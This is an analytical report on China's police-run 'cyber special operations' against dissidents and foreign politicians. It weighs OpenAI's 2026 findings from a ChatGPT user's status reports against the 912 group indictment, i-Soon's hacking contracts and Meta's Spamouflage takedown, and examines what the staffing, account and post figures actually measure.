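# The Scale and Organization of China's "Cyber Special Operations"

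## What OpenAI found and how far the evidence reaches

One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI associates with Chinese law enforcement, used the term "cyber special operations" (网络特战) for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and other perceived adversaries, inside China and abroad. The last two characters are the usual shorthand for military special operations. The phrase became known outside China on 25 February 2026, when OpenAI described the user's activity in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, one of the reports it publishes every few months on abuse of its AI models.

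The campaigns fall into two categories, which often overlap. A covert influence operation is an organized attempt to sway or silence people while hiding who is behind it. Transnational repression is a state's use of threats, harassment or force against its critics in other countries. A police employee who uses a fake account to flood an exile's posts with insults is doing both.

China's national police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, has subordinate bodies in provinces, cities and counties. Chinese police were suspected of doing this kind of work online before the OpenAI case. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of a campaign to silence and harass dissidents living in the United States, partly through fake social media accounts. That August, Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts, to people associated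 with Chinese law enforcement. The OpenAI case adds evidence from what appears to be the police's own paperwork.

### One account

OpenAI banned a single account, whose user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish periodic internal status reports on the operations. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what OpenAI took to be the same campaign, which was already under way.

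Lyngaas's CNN article, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compared the user's habit to keeping a diary. The comparison is vivid but a little misleading, because people don't usually write diaries for their employers, and the intended reader affects how much anyone should trust the contents.

OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, as it noted in a later report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The user was giving internal police paperwork to a foreign company that could read it. They could have edited it without OpenAI seeing it by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. The status reports themselves referred to locally deployed models of this kind.

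The chat logs remain unpublished. Readers have about ten pages of OpenAI's paraphrase, with a few quoted phrases and some screenshots of public posts. OpenAI did not name the user's province, give the date of the ban or say how many status reports it saw. Nor did it explain how it connected the user to law enforcement, and "associated with" is a loose phrase that could cover a serving officer, a civilian employee or a contractor. In the later report OpenAI was more forthcoming about a different group of accounts: it listed the police-style terminology in their prompts, then conceded that it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. (An operator, here and below, is a person who runs accounts or carries out other tasks in an operation.)

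Some news coverage has made stronger claims than OpenAI did. OpenAI referred to an "individual associated with" law enforcement, whom CNN called an "official". CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* at one point described the actor as a law enforcement agency, though it also noted that there is evidence of only one account. Jiji Press reported in *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) that the user asked ChatGPT to post and spread hostile comments about Takaichi, whereas OpenAI described a request for help with a plan that included such comments.

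### Claimed, matched, inferred

Three grades of evidence run through OpenAI's account, and it helps to have a word for each.

Something is *claimed* if the user wrote it and no outside source has confirmed it. The user wrote, for example, that Chinese operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI gave no name, date or place, so outsiders have nothing to look up.

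Open-source matching means searching public websites and social media for activity that fits a claim in the status reports. A claim is *matched* if investigators found such activity. For example, the user described an attempt to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by announcing his death with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in October 2023 that such material spread online that August. OpenAI also found an X account called the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023, but said it could not tie the account to any specific operation. Such a match is good evidence that the activity happened, but weaker evidence of who did it.

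A conclusion is *inferred* if OpenAI reached it by reasoning from claims and matches. The largest such conclusion is that Chinese law enforcement as a whole is carrying out a strategy of cyber special operations, with at least hundreds of staff. The user wrote mainly about one province but mentioned equivalent teams in others, and OpenAI inferred the national picture from those mentions. The user's own connection to law enforcement is also inferred, and is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't show its reasoning.

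### The hashtag and the exhibition hall

Some matches are much stronger evidence than others. The fake obituary was in the news two years before OpenAI's investigation, so anyone who had read about it could have claimed credit for it in a work report. The most useful matches are those that an outsider could not easily have copied.

The user wrote that cyber special operations teams had built a website publishing sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those exact words, in Chinese calligraphy, form the logo of revealscum[.]com, a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. The phrase is so unusual that the match is probably not a coincidence. But the logo was public, and OpenAI did not say when the user wrote about it, so the match alone is not enough to show that the user had inside knowledge.

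The hashtag is better evidence. In the status report from the end of October 2025, the user listed hashtags that the operation against Takaichi had launched, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found a small number of posts using it, starting in late October, on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists. The memes posted with it accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about US tariffs, two of the themes in the user's plan. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no views, shares, comments or similar responses. Because the posts reached so few people, a bystander was very unlikely to find the hashtag and include it in a report within days, which makes the match stronger. The user most likely had access to information from a live operation.

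On 19 November, one X account posted five tweets with the hashtag. Its only activity before that month was nine replies in January 2025 to a tweet by Li Ying, the dissident known online as "Teacher Li", who had quoted a study by the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted both Li and the group. The user had separately described attacks on Li and on Safeguard Defenders, so a single obscure account links three of the targets in the status reports.

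Access to one operation does not prove the user's other claims. OpenAI acknowledged that it "cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims." Checking some of them would require records that only the social media platforms hold, and others concern offline events. For instance, the user described abusive reporting, which means filing false complaints with a platform to get someone's account restricted or removed. An outsider can see that an account is restricted, but not who complained about it or whether the complaints had any effect.

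### Work reports as evidence

The status reports were presumably meant for superiors, which would give the writers reason to make their unit look busy and effective. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives had also used ChatGPT to update their bosses.

OpenAI's other cases show that documents of this kind can be accurate or mostly aspirational. In 2025 it caught an operation that had used its models to write what looked like marketing material, which boasted of fake social media campaigns and efforts to recruit intelligence sources. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that these claims matched the operation's online activity. By contrast, the February 2026 report describes a user connected to Rybar, a Russian network, who worked on proposals for interference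 campaigns in Africa with budgets of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could find no matching activity on the ground. Sales pitches differ from work reports, though, because they describe what a client might buy, while a superior may be able to check a subordinate's account of last month's work.

Some of what the user reported was unflattering. By their own assessment, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Takaichi. In another update, they recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn over 300 shares or comments. These figures make the reports more credible, because someone inventing a success would have chosen better ones, but they don't prove that the reports are accurate. A unit judged on output would have reason to inflate its number of posts, and it could use a complaint about lost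 accounts to request more resources.

The claims about effects on people deserve the most caution. The user wrote that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely because of the harassment. A unit would have a strong incentive to report such results, and its superiors would struggle to check them, since an exile may go quiet for many reasons. OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment that the user also described. It also found that the accounts of Li and two other targets were still active on 30 November 2025.

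The user could describe their own province's teams firsthand, but may have known other provinces only through circulars and meetings. Someone who sends police documents to an American chatbot also may not be typical of the people who do this work, and may be less careful than most of them.

### OpenAI's interests

OpenAI is the source of this evidence and also has an interest in it. It competes with the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen, model families it named in connection with the operations. It also wants things from the US government. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), an earlier OpenAI case study of accounts apparently connected to Chinese government entities, referred to the company's submission to the US AI Action Plan. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI called data centers a foundation of American technological leadership and described Chinese campaigns against them and against OpenAI.

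OpenAI stated most clearly what it wanted readers to take from the February case in its policy newsletter of the same day, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, wrote there that advantage in AI will go partly to "whoever sets the defaults", and asked whether democratic societies would adapt fast enough. Baker also acknowledged that hardly anyone had engaged with the posts, writing, "Engagement was limited. But that's not the point." Baker considered institutional capacity, meaning standing teams, staff and routine, a better measure.

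That may well be right. A police unit does not disband just because its memes get few views. But the more alarming reading of the case is harder for outsiders to check, because the evidence for capacity comes overwhelmingly from the user's own descriptions, whereas anyone can count views.

OpenAI's interests are a reason to question which cases it writes up, which passages it paraphrases, and what it calls them, but not to think that it made anything up. It published unflattering findings, including that its model had edited reports on the harassment of dissidents, and it included the poor viewing figures. When the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models, OpenAI said that it could not confirm this, although the claim suited it commercially.

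### Beijing's reply and outside opinion

China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected the allegation at a news conference on 26 February without addressing the hashtag, the website or any other detail that could be disputed. She said she was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov's Bloomberg story, *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. The ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026*, does not include the exchange.

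There is little independent opinion on the report, and outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's analysis without the logs. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lyngaas that the report "clearly demonstrates" how China is using AI tools to enhance information operations. Horowitz was responding to OpenAI's account and offered no separate evidence, and OpenAI's account of how AI was used relies heavily on what the user said.

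The targets were more willing to treat the matter as settled. The *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, apparently from Li's team, said the report confirmed what overseas dissidents had experienced for years. Targets are good witnesses to the harassment, but they are no better placed than anyone else to know about the offices behind it. The statement still repeated the user's staffing figure for the province as though it were documented fact.

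In March 2026, the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and the Tokyo company Sakana AI published an analysis, done without OpenAI's help, of 400,000 social media posts critical of Japan. According to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, they judged it highly likely that the Chinese government had begun posting such material in volume six days after Takaichi spoke about a possible intervention over Taiwan. This supports the idea of a state campaign against Japan's position in late 2025, but it does not show that the police were running it, and it has no bearing on what the user wrote about dissidents.

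## Who does the work: provincial police teams, central direction and contractors

OpenAI presents its evidence on staffing in three sentences. In one draft status report, the user wrote that 300 operators in their province had worked on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms. OpenAI based its national estimate of "at least hundreds of operators" on this figure and on mentions of equivalent teams in other provinces.

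It had good reason to stop there, because "equivalent" is ambiguous. The plural "provinces" implies at least two more teams, which would make at least 900 operators in total if "equivalent" means equal in size. But "equivalent" is OpenAI's paraphrase and may mean only that the other teams do the same job, even if they have as few as 20 people.

The Chinese mainland has 31 provincial-level units: 22 provinces, five autonomous regions and four cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, that rank as provinces. If each had 300 operators, the total would be 9,300, but there is no evidence that each has a team, let alone one of that size. Guangdong has more than thirty times as many people as Tibet, so their police are unlikely to need identical teams. The total could also be higher than 9,300, since the user's province may be below average and the sum leaves out anyone who works for the ministry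 itself.

It is also unclear whether the 300 are full-time staff, officers who post between other duties, or everyone who took part at some point. They worked on both Chinese and foreign platforms, and by the user's account the Chinese platforms received far more of the posts. The number of people in the province who work full time on exiles and foreign politicians could therefore be much smaller than 300. If the user's account is accurate, it is safe to conclude that there are hundreds of operators, and a few thousand is plausible. The figure of 9,300 comes from multiplication and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate.

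### From the ministry to the county

The multiplication makes sense only if one province is a fair guide to the rest. It would be if the ministry ordered every province to set up a standard police team, but not if provinces set up their own teams as they saw fit.

*The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency* (Goto and Seto, 2025), by two researchers at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the police hierarchy. The Ministry of Public Security is at the top, and its minister also holds the rank of State Councilor, just below the vice premiers. The police authorities of the provinces and autonomous regions come next, followed by city and county bureaus, then local sub-bureaus and offices. Higher levels guide lower ones, and the 1995 People's Police Law requires them to supervise lower levels' law enforcement. Local police, including provincial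 chiefs, also answer to the Communist Party committee and government of their own area.

The ministry sets priorities for the whole system. At a national meeting of police chiefs in January 2024, it ranked defending "political security", which in practice means the Party's hold on power, second only to carrying out the Party's absolute leadership. The tasks under that heading included stopping infiltration and subversion by hostile foreign forces and stepping up "online struggles". Provincial chiefs have to work on these tasks, but they have plenty of room to decide how to do so and how many people to assign.

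Goto and Seto trace the provincial police's work on foreign targets to Xi Jinping's 2014 "Holistic Approach to National Security", which treats threats at home and abroad as connected. On that view, critics overseas pose much the same problem as critics in China, so the police deal with both.

Local officials also have their own reasons to watch foreign platforms. *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund study (Ohlberg 2026), points to a 2016 central directive that made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", meaning surges of online criticism. An incident that escalates can damage an official's career, and it can start on X as easily as on Weibo. So a city police bureau may want to monitor foreign social media and have accounts there even if nobody in Beijing has asked it to.

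### The 912 group

The best evidence of central direction is a criminal complaint that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed on 17 April 2023, nearly three years before OpenAI's report. The prosecutors accused 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security of belonging to a task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group". The U.S. Department of Justice, in *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* (2023), described the group as a "troll farm" used to attack Chinese dissidents in the United States. A complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement and has to show only probable cause, so everything that follows about the group is allegation.

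The group's command center was inside the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau. In their analysis of the complaint, Goto and Seto note that the accused included officers from three of the ministry's own bureaus. The First Bureau handles domestic counterintelligence and the suppression of political exiles, the Fifth investigates crime, and the Eleventh is responsible for internet security. Police forces in more than 15 provinces and other jurisdictions also sent officers. Goto and Seto conclude that the project was nationwide and ran on instructions from the central government.

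That is a reasonable conclusion about this project, but it doesn't confirm the ChatGPT user's account of provincial teams, because a province could lend officers to Beijing without having a team of its own. Such loans would still be an obvious way for methods to spread from Beijing to the provinces.

Ministry headquarters chose the topics, which according to the Justice Department included human rights in Hong Kong and Xinjiang, the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and the supposed advantages of China's political system over democracy. The group's leaders also sent out "taskings", orders to use its accounts on a particular issue. A Bloomberg story carried by Stars and Stripes (2023) gives two examples from the complaint. In about August 2021, the order was to answer the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a Chinese laboratory by demanding an investigation of American laboratories. In May 2022,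 the order was to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to highlight police brutality and racism in the United States, and an account the group controlled then posted about both.

Some orders concerned a single person. Headquarters had a standing order to harass a critic whom the complaint calls Victim-1 and who closely matches Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York. Members of the group monitored Guo's accounts every day, including weekends and holidays, and one member posted about him 120 times on Facebook. Some of the group's accounts made death threats, and others demanded that US authorities arrest Victim-1. (In March 2023, a month before prosecutors unsealed the complaint, US authorities did arrest Guo, on fraud charges.)

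A March 2020 proposal, which Goto and Seto cite from the complaint, also shows the ministry's interest in foreign platforms. It called for monitoring dissent on foreign social media and put Twitter's share of attacks on China and the Party at about 80%. No method is given for that figure, but it may explain why the police cared so much about a site that is blocked in China.

SC Media's *DoJ* (2023), citing the FBI's affidavit, reports that four to ten officers worked each shift in a "duty room" staffed around the clock. New members received step-by-step guides to registering accounts, finding approved articles, translating them and replying to other users so that the posts would not look like flooding. The group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several false personas without being caught.

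With three shifts a day, the duty room would need roughly 12 to 30 officers, which is consistent with prosecutors charging 34 members of the group. The complaint therefore describes a national command post staffed by dozens, while the ChatGPT user later claimed 300 operators in one province. The figures are compatible, because the FBI may have identified only some of the members, the provinces may have done most of the posting, and the work may have grown after 2022. The user may also have overcounted.

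The project had a command post in Beijing, and its police worked with other Party and state bodies. In a chat from about June 2020, one officer complained of having to work with so many people from the United Front Work Department, the Party body that cultivates supporters outside the Party, including among Chinese people abroad. The group also passed information about possible targets to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

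No court has tested these allegations. The Justice Department's announcement, last updated in November 2024, lists all 34 defendants as at large and probably in China, and no arrest or trial has come to light since. China rejects the case entirely. Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin called it a "manipulation of facts", and the Ministry of Public Security accused the Justice Department of fabricating evidence, according to CGTN's *China protests over U.S. prosecution of Chinese police officers* (2023). The latter ministry's total of 40 officers includes police charged outside the 912 complaint.

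It is unclear whether the 912 group and the "cyber special operations" belong to one program. OpenAI cited the complaint as a precedent for several of the user's tactics but did not place the user in the group. The Spamouflage network links the two indirectly. Goto and Seto found that some of the 912 group's targets, timing and techniques overlap with Spamouflage's, and the website that the user called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" belongs to that network. This makes a common origin more likely, but Spamouflage is a name that outside researchers gave to a pattern of activity, and more than one office could have produced it.

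### Buying the work in

Some of the work goes to private companies, and this part is much less centralized. The best-documented contractor is i-Soon (Anxun in Chinese), a hacking company whose internal documents appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2024. In March 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against eight of its employees and two police officers, one in Chengdu and the other in Shenzhen. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* (2025), i-Soon had more than 100 employees at times and worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of Public Security or the Ministry of State Security between about 2016 and 2023, charging them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These too are allegations, and all ten defendants were at large when prosecutors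 announced the charges.

Sometimes a bureau ordered a particular hack. At other times i-Soon broke in first and then tried to sell the data to bureaus that might want it. It also trained police employees to hack without its help. i-Soon could offer the same stolen data to several bureaus because they were separate buyers, each with its own budget and interests. The U.S. Department of Justice likewise says in the indictment that the bureaus "sometimes operate independently of one another".

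Goto and Seto reach a similar conclusion from the leaked files, describing a "decentralized ecosystem" in which local agencies build up and use their own capabilities. One list in the files, from about 2016 to 2018, has 32 contracts, 18 of them under "public security". The final customers were mostly local police or state security offices, although some contracts ran through front companies.

Most of this was espionage rather than online harassment of exiles, but i-Soon also sold a product called the "Public Opinion Guidance and Control Platform (Overseas)". It could track keywords, and it could send someone a phishing link, take over their Twitter account even if they used multi-factor authentication, and then post, delete, comment and like from it. A stolen account is useful for an influence operation because it has a real history and perhaps real followers, which a new fake account lacks.

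The figure of 43 combines police and state security customers. It covers anything i-Soon sold, and many of these customers may have wanted only stolen email. The indictment places them in at least 31 "provinces and municipalities". The mainland has 31 provincial-level units, but "municipalities" may include ordinary cities, so the figure does not show that i-Soon had a customer in every province. Even if it did, buying from a hacking company would not show that a customer employed 300 operators.

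i-Soon is one firm in a large market. Ohlberg went through company websites, procurement records and the leaked documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and found an industry that sells "public sentiment" services to thousands of government offices. The customers include police bureaus, but also propaganda departments, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices. No company dominates. Agencies routinely hire different vendors, many of them local. Most of the demand is for watching Chinese social media, but a growing number of authorities want foreign platforms covered too, along with control of thousands of fake accounts. Some of these are in what Ohlberg calls "fifth-tier cities", places with few international connections.

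Ohlberg's finding makes the ChatGPT user's claims more believable, because it would not be unusual for a province to have its own capacity to act on foreign platforms. It also makes the total harder to estimate, since a police force that buys a service may need few operators of its own. OpenAI did not say whether the 300 included contractors.

Police may not get what vendors advertise. In its own documents, GoLaxy complains of limited funding and difficulty creating fake personas on Facebook. Vendors designed their products for a domestic internet where the authorities can delete what they dislike, a power the authorities lack abroad.

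### Two more sets of ChatGPT accounts

In June 2026, OpenAI described two more groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned. They show how unclear the distinction between police and contractors can be.

OpenAI called the first group the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients, although OpenAI named neither the company nor the clients. They aimed much of their output at Americans, posing as ordinary US residents to post comments and cartoons that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for insults to direct at Li Ying, one of the February user's targets, but it refused to write personal attacks on Li.

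In one scheme, they posed as Chinese immigrants living in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and wrote to a YouTuber, a former police officer in China now living in the US, to encourage videos about America's failings. Like the February user, they had ChatGPT edit their work reports. One report, on Facebook, recommended building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating account activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination.

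A Chinese province has no obvious reason to care about American electricity prices. Perhaps the theme came from the central authorities and reached the company through its provincial clients. The company may equally have picked a topical subject to show that it was busy, or had another client. OpenAI's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that any of the provincial clients were police.

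The second group, which OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", looks more like the police. Its users asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, petitioning (formally taking grievances to the authorities), traffic enforcement and incidents involving police. They also asked about crowd movements in Shanghai. One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army" (水军), a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group also produced cartoons and comments about US tariffs and technology policy, harassed dissidents, and generated material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters used in Taiwan.

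That mixture would make sense in a police office that watches its own city and must also fill a quota of foreign propaganda. But a company that sells monitoring to the police would use the same vocabulary, because its customers do. One user asked ChatGPT to sketch a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts, the sort of product sold by the vendors Ohlberg describes. OpenAI was therefore right to leave the question of affiliation open.

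### A central program or many local ones?

The evidence can support two quite different pictures of who is in charge.

In one, the ministry runs a national program and the provinces are its branches. The 912 complaint is the main support for this, with its orders from headquarters and its officers from more than 15 provinces. The user's mention of equivalent teams fits as well, and so does the choice of Sanae Takaichi as a target, since provincial police would be taking quite a risk if they attacked a foreign prime minister on their own initiative. (Takaichi's criticism of human rights in Inner Mongolia, which preceded the user's request for a plan, could have annoyed regional officials as much as national ones.)

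Many local units may do similar things because they have similar incentives. They all receive the same priorities from Beijing, fear the same public opinion incidents and can buy from the same vendors. The i-Soon case and Ohlberg's procurement records support this explanation, as does an example that Goto and Seto take from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which suspected a local police agency in Yancheng, Jiangsu province, of involvement in an online influence operation.

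The February user and the company in the June report both targeted Li Ying, but this doesn't show that they worked from a common list. Li is one of the best-known Chinese dissidents online, and two offices with no contact could easily have picked him.

The evidence best fits a mixed arrangement in which the center names the most important targets and themes and sometimes borrows staff for its own projects, while provinces and cities decide how many people to assign, which tools to use and what to buy. Much Chinese policy works this way. However, this reading depends on combining allegations about an office in Beijing up to 2022 with one user's account of an unnamed province in 2025. Goto and Seto, who know the 912 complaint well, still list central control and local agencies' discretion among the questions for future research.

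If staffing is a local decision, some provinces may have large teams and others only a contractor and a few part-timers. A ministry document setting staffing levels would settle the question, but none has become public.

### The much larger army of commentators

China is also known for a far bigger group of people who post on the government's behalf, and news about "cyber special operations" can easily confuse the two groups. Party and government departments have long had staff who comment on Chinese social media to steer discussions or drown them out. They are nicknamed the "50-Cent Party" after the fee they supposedly earn per post, but Ohlberg explains that pay varies a great deal and that many posters are government employees or unpaid volunteers.

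The largest number in circulation is for the volunteers. Ohlberg, writing in April 2026, refers to a part-time network of 20 million people organized through the Communist Youth League, citing a 2021 Jamestown Foundation article. The estimate is therefore about five years old, and it describes how many people the authorities can call on, not how many post on a given day. Even 9,300 police operators would equal less than 0.05 percent of that number.

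The volunteers also do different work. A student who shares an upbeat story about Xinjiang at the Youth League's request is taking part in propaganda, mostly for a domestic audience. The operators in the ChatGPT user's status reports worked against named targets, used false identities and could call on police powers against people inside China. Counting the volunteers as operators would make the operations look thousands of times larger than the user claimed.

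The two groups overlap slightly. The user's 300 operators also worked on Chinese platforms, where paid commentators and volunteers are active, and some of the accounts in the operations belonged to people who were only following the operators' directions. The groups are also managed in similar ways. "Army Dog", a commercial system for running commentators, lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, coordinate when and where comments appear, and track who has posted. Most of these functions resemble the work of the officers in the Beijing duty room.

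## Accounts, platforms and posts: what the numbers measure

The user's status reports also gave totals for accounts, platforms and posts, which are easier to misread than the staffing figures. According to OpenAI, the user wrote that the operations ran on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 "foreign" social media platforms, with millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones. Elsewhere, OpenAI's report gives two more figures that have a different scope.

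| Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of accounts | Chinese and foreign networks together | Claimed by the user |
| Millions of posts | Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat | Claimed by the user |
| Tens of thousands of posts | Foreign platforms | Claimed by the user |
| Over 300 platforms | Foreign platforms | Claimed by the user |
| Over 50,000 posts on over 200 platforms | One unit's posts on Western platforms | Claimed by the user |
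| "Scores of platforms" | The whole effort | OpenAI's own summary |

By the user's own account, most of the posts appeared on networks that the Chinese authorities already control. The user reported millions of posts, but only tens of thousands on foreign platforms. Since "millions" means at least 2 million and "tens of thousands" means less than 100,000, foreign platforms received under 5 percent of the posts. Taiwan News wrote that the operations spanned Weibo, WeChat and more than 300 foreign platforms, "generating millions of posts". Nothing in that sentence is false, but many readers will conclude from it that Chinese police put millions of posts on foreign sites.

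In its summary, OpenAI refers somewhat loosely to "thousands of fake accounts". In the body of the report, it puts the total number of accounts in the thousands and says only that many were either fake or directed by the operation. A directed account may belong to a real person. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were of each kind or how many were on foreign platforms.

The platform figures count different things. The user put the total number of foreign platforms at over 300. The figure of over 200 comes from an update on a single unit and counts only Western platforms, so those sites could all be among the 300. Pixiv in Japan and VKontakte in Russia, for example, are foreign to China but not Western. OpenAI uses the phrase "scores of platforms" in passages summarizing what the evidence suggests. A score is 20, so 300 platforms are technically "scores", but a writer who accepted the user's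 figure would more naturally say "hundreds". OpenAI did not explain its wording, but it probably chose a vaguer word because it could not check the number.

None of the totals has a stated time period. Two million posts in a month would imply a very different operation from two million in five years. It is also unclear whether the totals are national. If China's foreign posts totaled fewer than 100,000, the one unit that made over 50,000 of them would account for more than half, which is hard to believe if other provinces have equivalent teams. The "tens of thousands" more likely covers only the user's own province, a short period, or both.

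### What Meta saw in 2023

Meta's takedown of Spamouflage in August 2023 is the best test of whether such numbers are plausible, because Meta could examine the accounts directly. *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) lists 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts that the company removed, so the user's "thousands of accounts" is unremarkable by comparison.

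The network was active on more than 50 platforms and forums. These included X, YouTube and Reddit, as well as the Nigerian forum Nairaland, the Indonesian forum Kaskus and, apparently, the comments section of the Financial Times' Chinese edition. Posts attacking a Chinese virologist appeared on TripAdvisor. A police unit could reach a count of 300 social media platforms if it included every local forum and comments section.

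Meta also found signs of office work. Clusters of accounts in different parts of China were busy in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, with lulls at lunch and supper and a final burst of activity in the evening. Clusters hundreds of miles apart connected through the same proxy servers, which hide a user's location. Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments, occasionally with what looked like a serial number attached, as though someone had pasted them from a numbered list. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that operators in several places received their internet access and content from a central source.

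This fits the user's description well, but the two companies' findings are not fully independent. Ben Nimmo, who led Meta's threat intelligence work in 2023, is now principal investigator at OpenAI and spoke to reporters about the February case. The evidence does differ, since Meta had account records and OpenAI had one user's chats.

### The 50,000-post update

The user's most detailed figures come from the update on their own unit. The update recorded over 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments.

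Dividing 50,000 posts by 200 platforms gives an average of 250 posts per platform, but both numbers are minimums, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower. Fewer than 150 posts out of more than 50,000 is less than 0.3 percent, and that limit holds however far above 50,000 the real total was.

The posts were probably spread very unevenly, so an average of 250 per platform doesn't imply steady activity on every one. Suppose that X, YouTube and Facebook received 40,000 of them. The remaining 197 or so sites would then average about 50 each, and some might have a single post from an account that nobody used again. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so there is no way to tell whether the operation had a real presence on all 200 platforms or only on ten, with a few posts on each of the others.

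A count of posts is also a poor measure of how much the unit wrote. Spamouflage typically had each fake account post the same article five to ten times over a few days, and it used many accounts on many platforms, so one article could appear hundreds of times. If the unit did the same and posted each article 200 times, its 50,000 posts would contain only 250 different articles.

The unit's size is unclear. If it was the province's whole team of 300, each operator made about 170 posts. That is roughly eight per working day if the update covered a month, which is a plausible workload, and less than one if it covered a year. A much smaller unit would have needed either a longer period or a lot of copying to make as many posts.

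The figure of 0.3 percent doesn't show what happened to the other 99.7 percent, which could have received 299 shares each or none. Data from a comparable case suggest that most received close to none. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) recalls six networks aimed at the 2022 US midterm elections, three of which Twitter had connected to China and three to Iran. Together they produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 (84 percent) got no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so an average across all the tweets would have represented neither that tweet nor a typical one.

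The update also doesn't identify who shared the posts. Nimmo and colleagues found that many of the comments on Spamouflage posts came from other Spamouflage accounts. An operation with thousands of accounts could share a post more than 300 times without any outside readers. Follower counts are also unreliable. About 560,000 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages, but Meta judged that the operators had probably bought the Pages from spammers, along with fake followers mostly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. Fewer than ten accounts had joined the network's Groups.

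The unit counted posts with more than 300 shares or comments, perhaps because that threshold was a performance target.

### Why spread posts so thinly?

An operation seeking readers would normally concentrate on the few sites with large audiences. It might use hundreds of sites instead for several reasons, and the evidence for them varies.

The best-supported explanation for posting on many platforms is that it helps content survive takedowns. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that "spraying" an article across many platforms made it resilient, since many different companies would have to act to remove it for good. They also thought that detection by the large platforms had probably pushed the network toward smaller ones, where it could plant an article and then share the link on Facebook. If Facebook removed the account, the article stayed online and another account could share it.

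Several sites can also lend each other credibility. Meta traced one attempt to blame the United States for COVID-19 through four steps. Spamouflage put a 66-page "research paper" on Zenodo, a site where scientists share papers and data. It made two videos promoting the paper and uploaded them to YouTube and Vimeo. Then it wrote an article that cited the paper and embedded the videos, and posted this on LiveJournal, Tumblr and Medium. Finally, its accounts spread the links on Facebook, X, Reddit and elsewhere. Someone who met the article at the end of this chain would find a source behind it, and another source behind that. (The effect would have been better if the paper had not misspelled the names of its main characters throughout.)

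Operators may also aim to fill the search results for a person's name, but the evidence is mixed. The user claimed that operators had created dozens of copies of the dissident Hui Bo's X account so that people searching for Hui would find the copies, and OpenAI did find a number of such accounts. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest to keep its citizens from finding out what is happening. Bier said 5 to 10 million accounts were available for this but gave no evidence for the figure.

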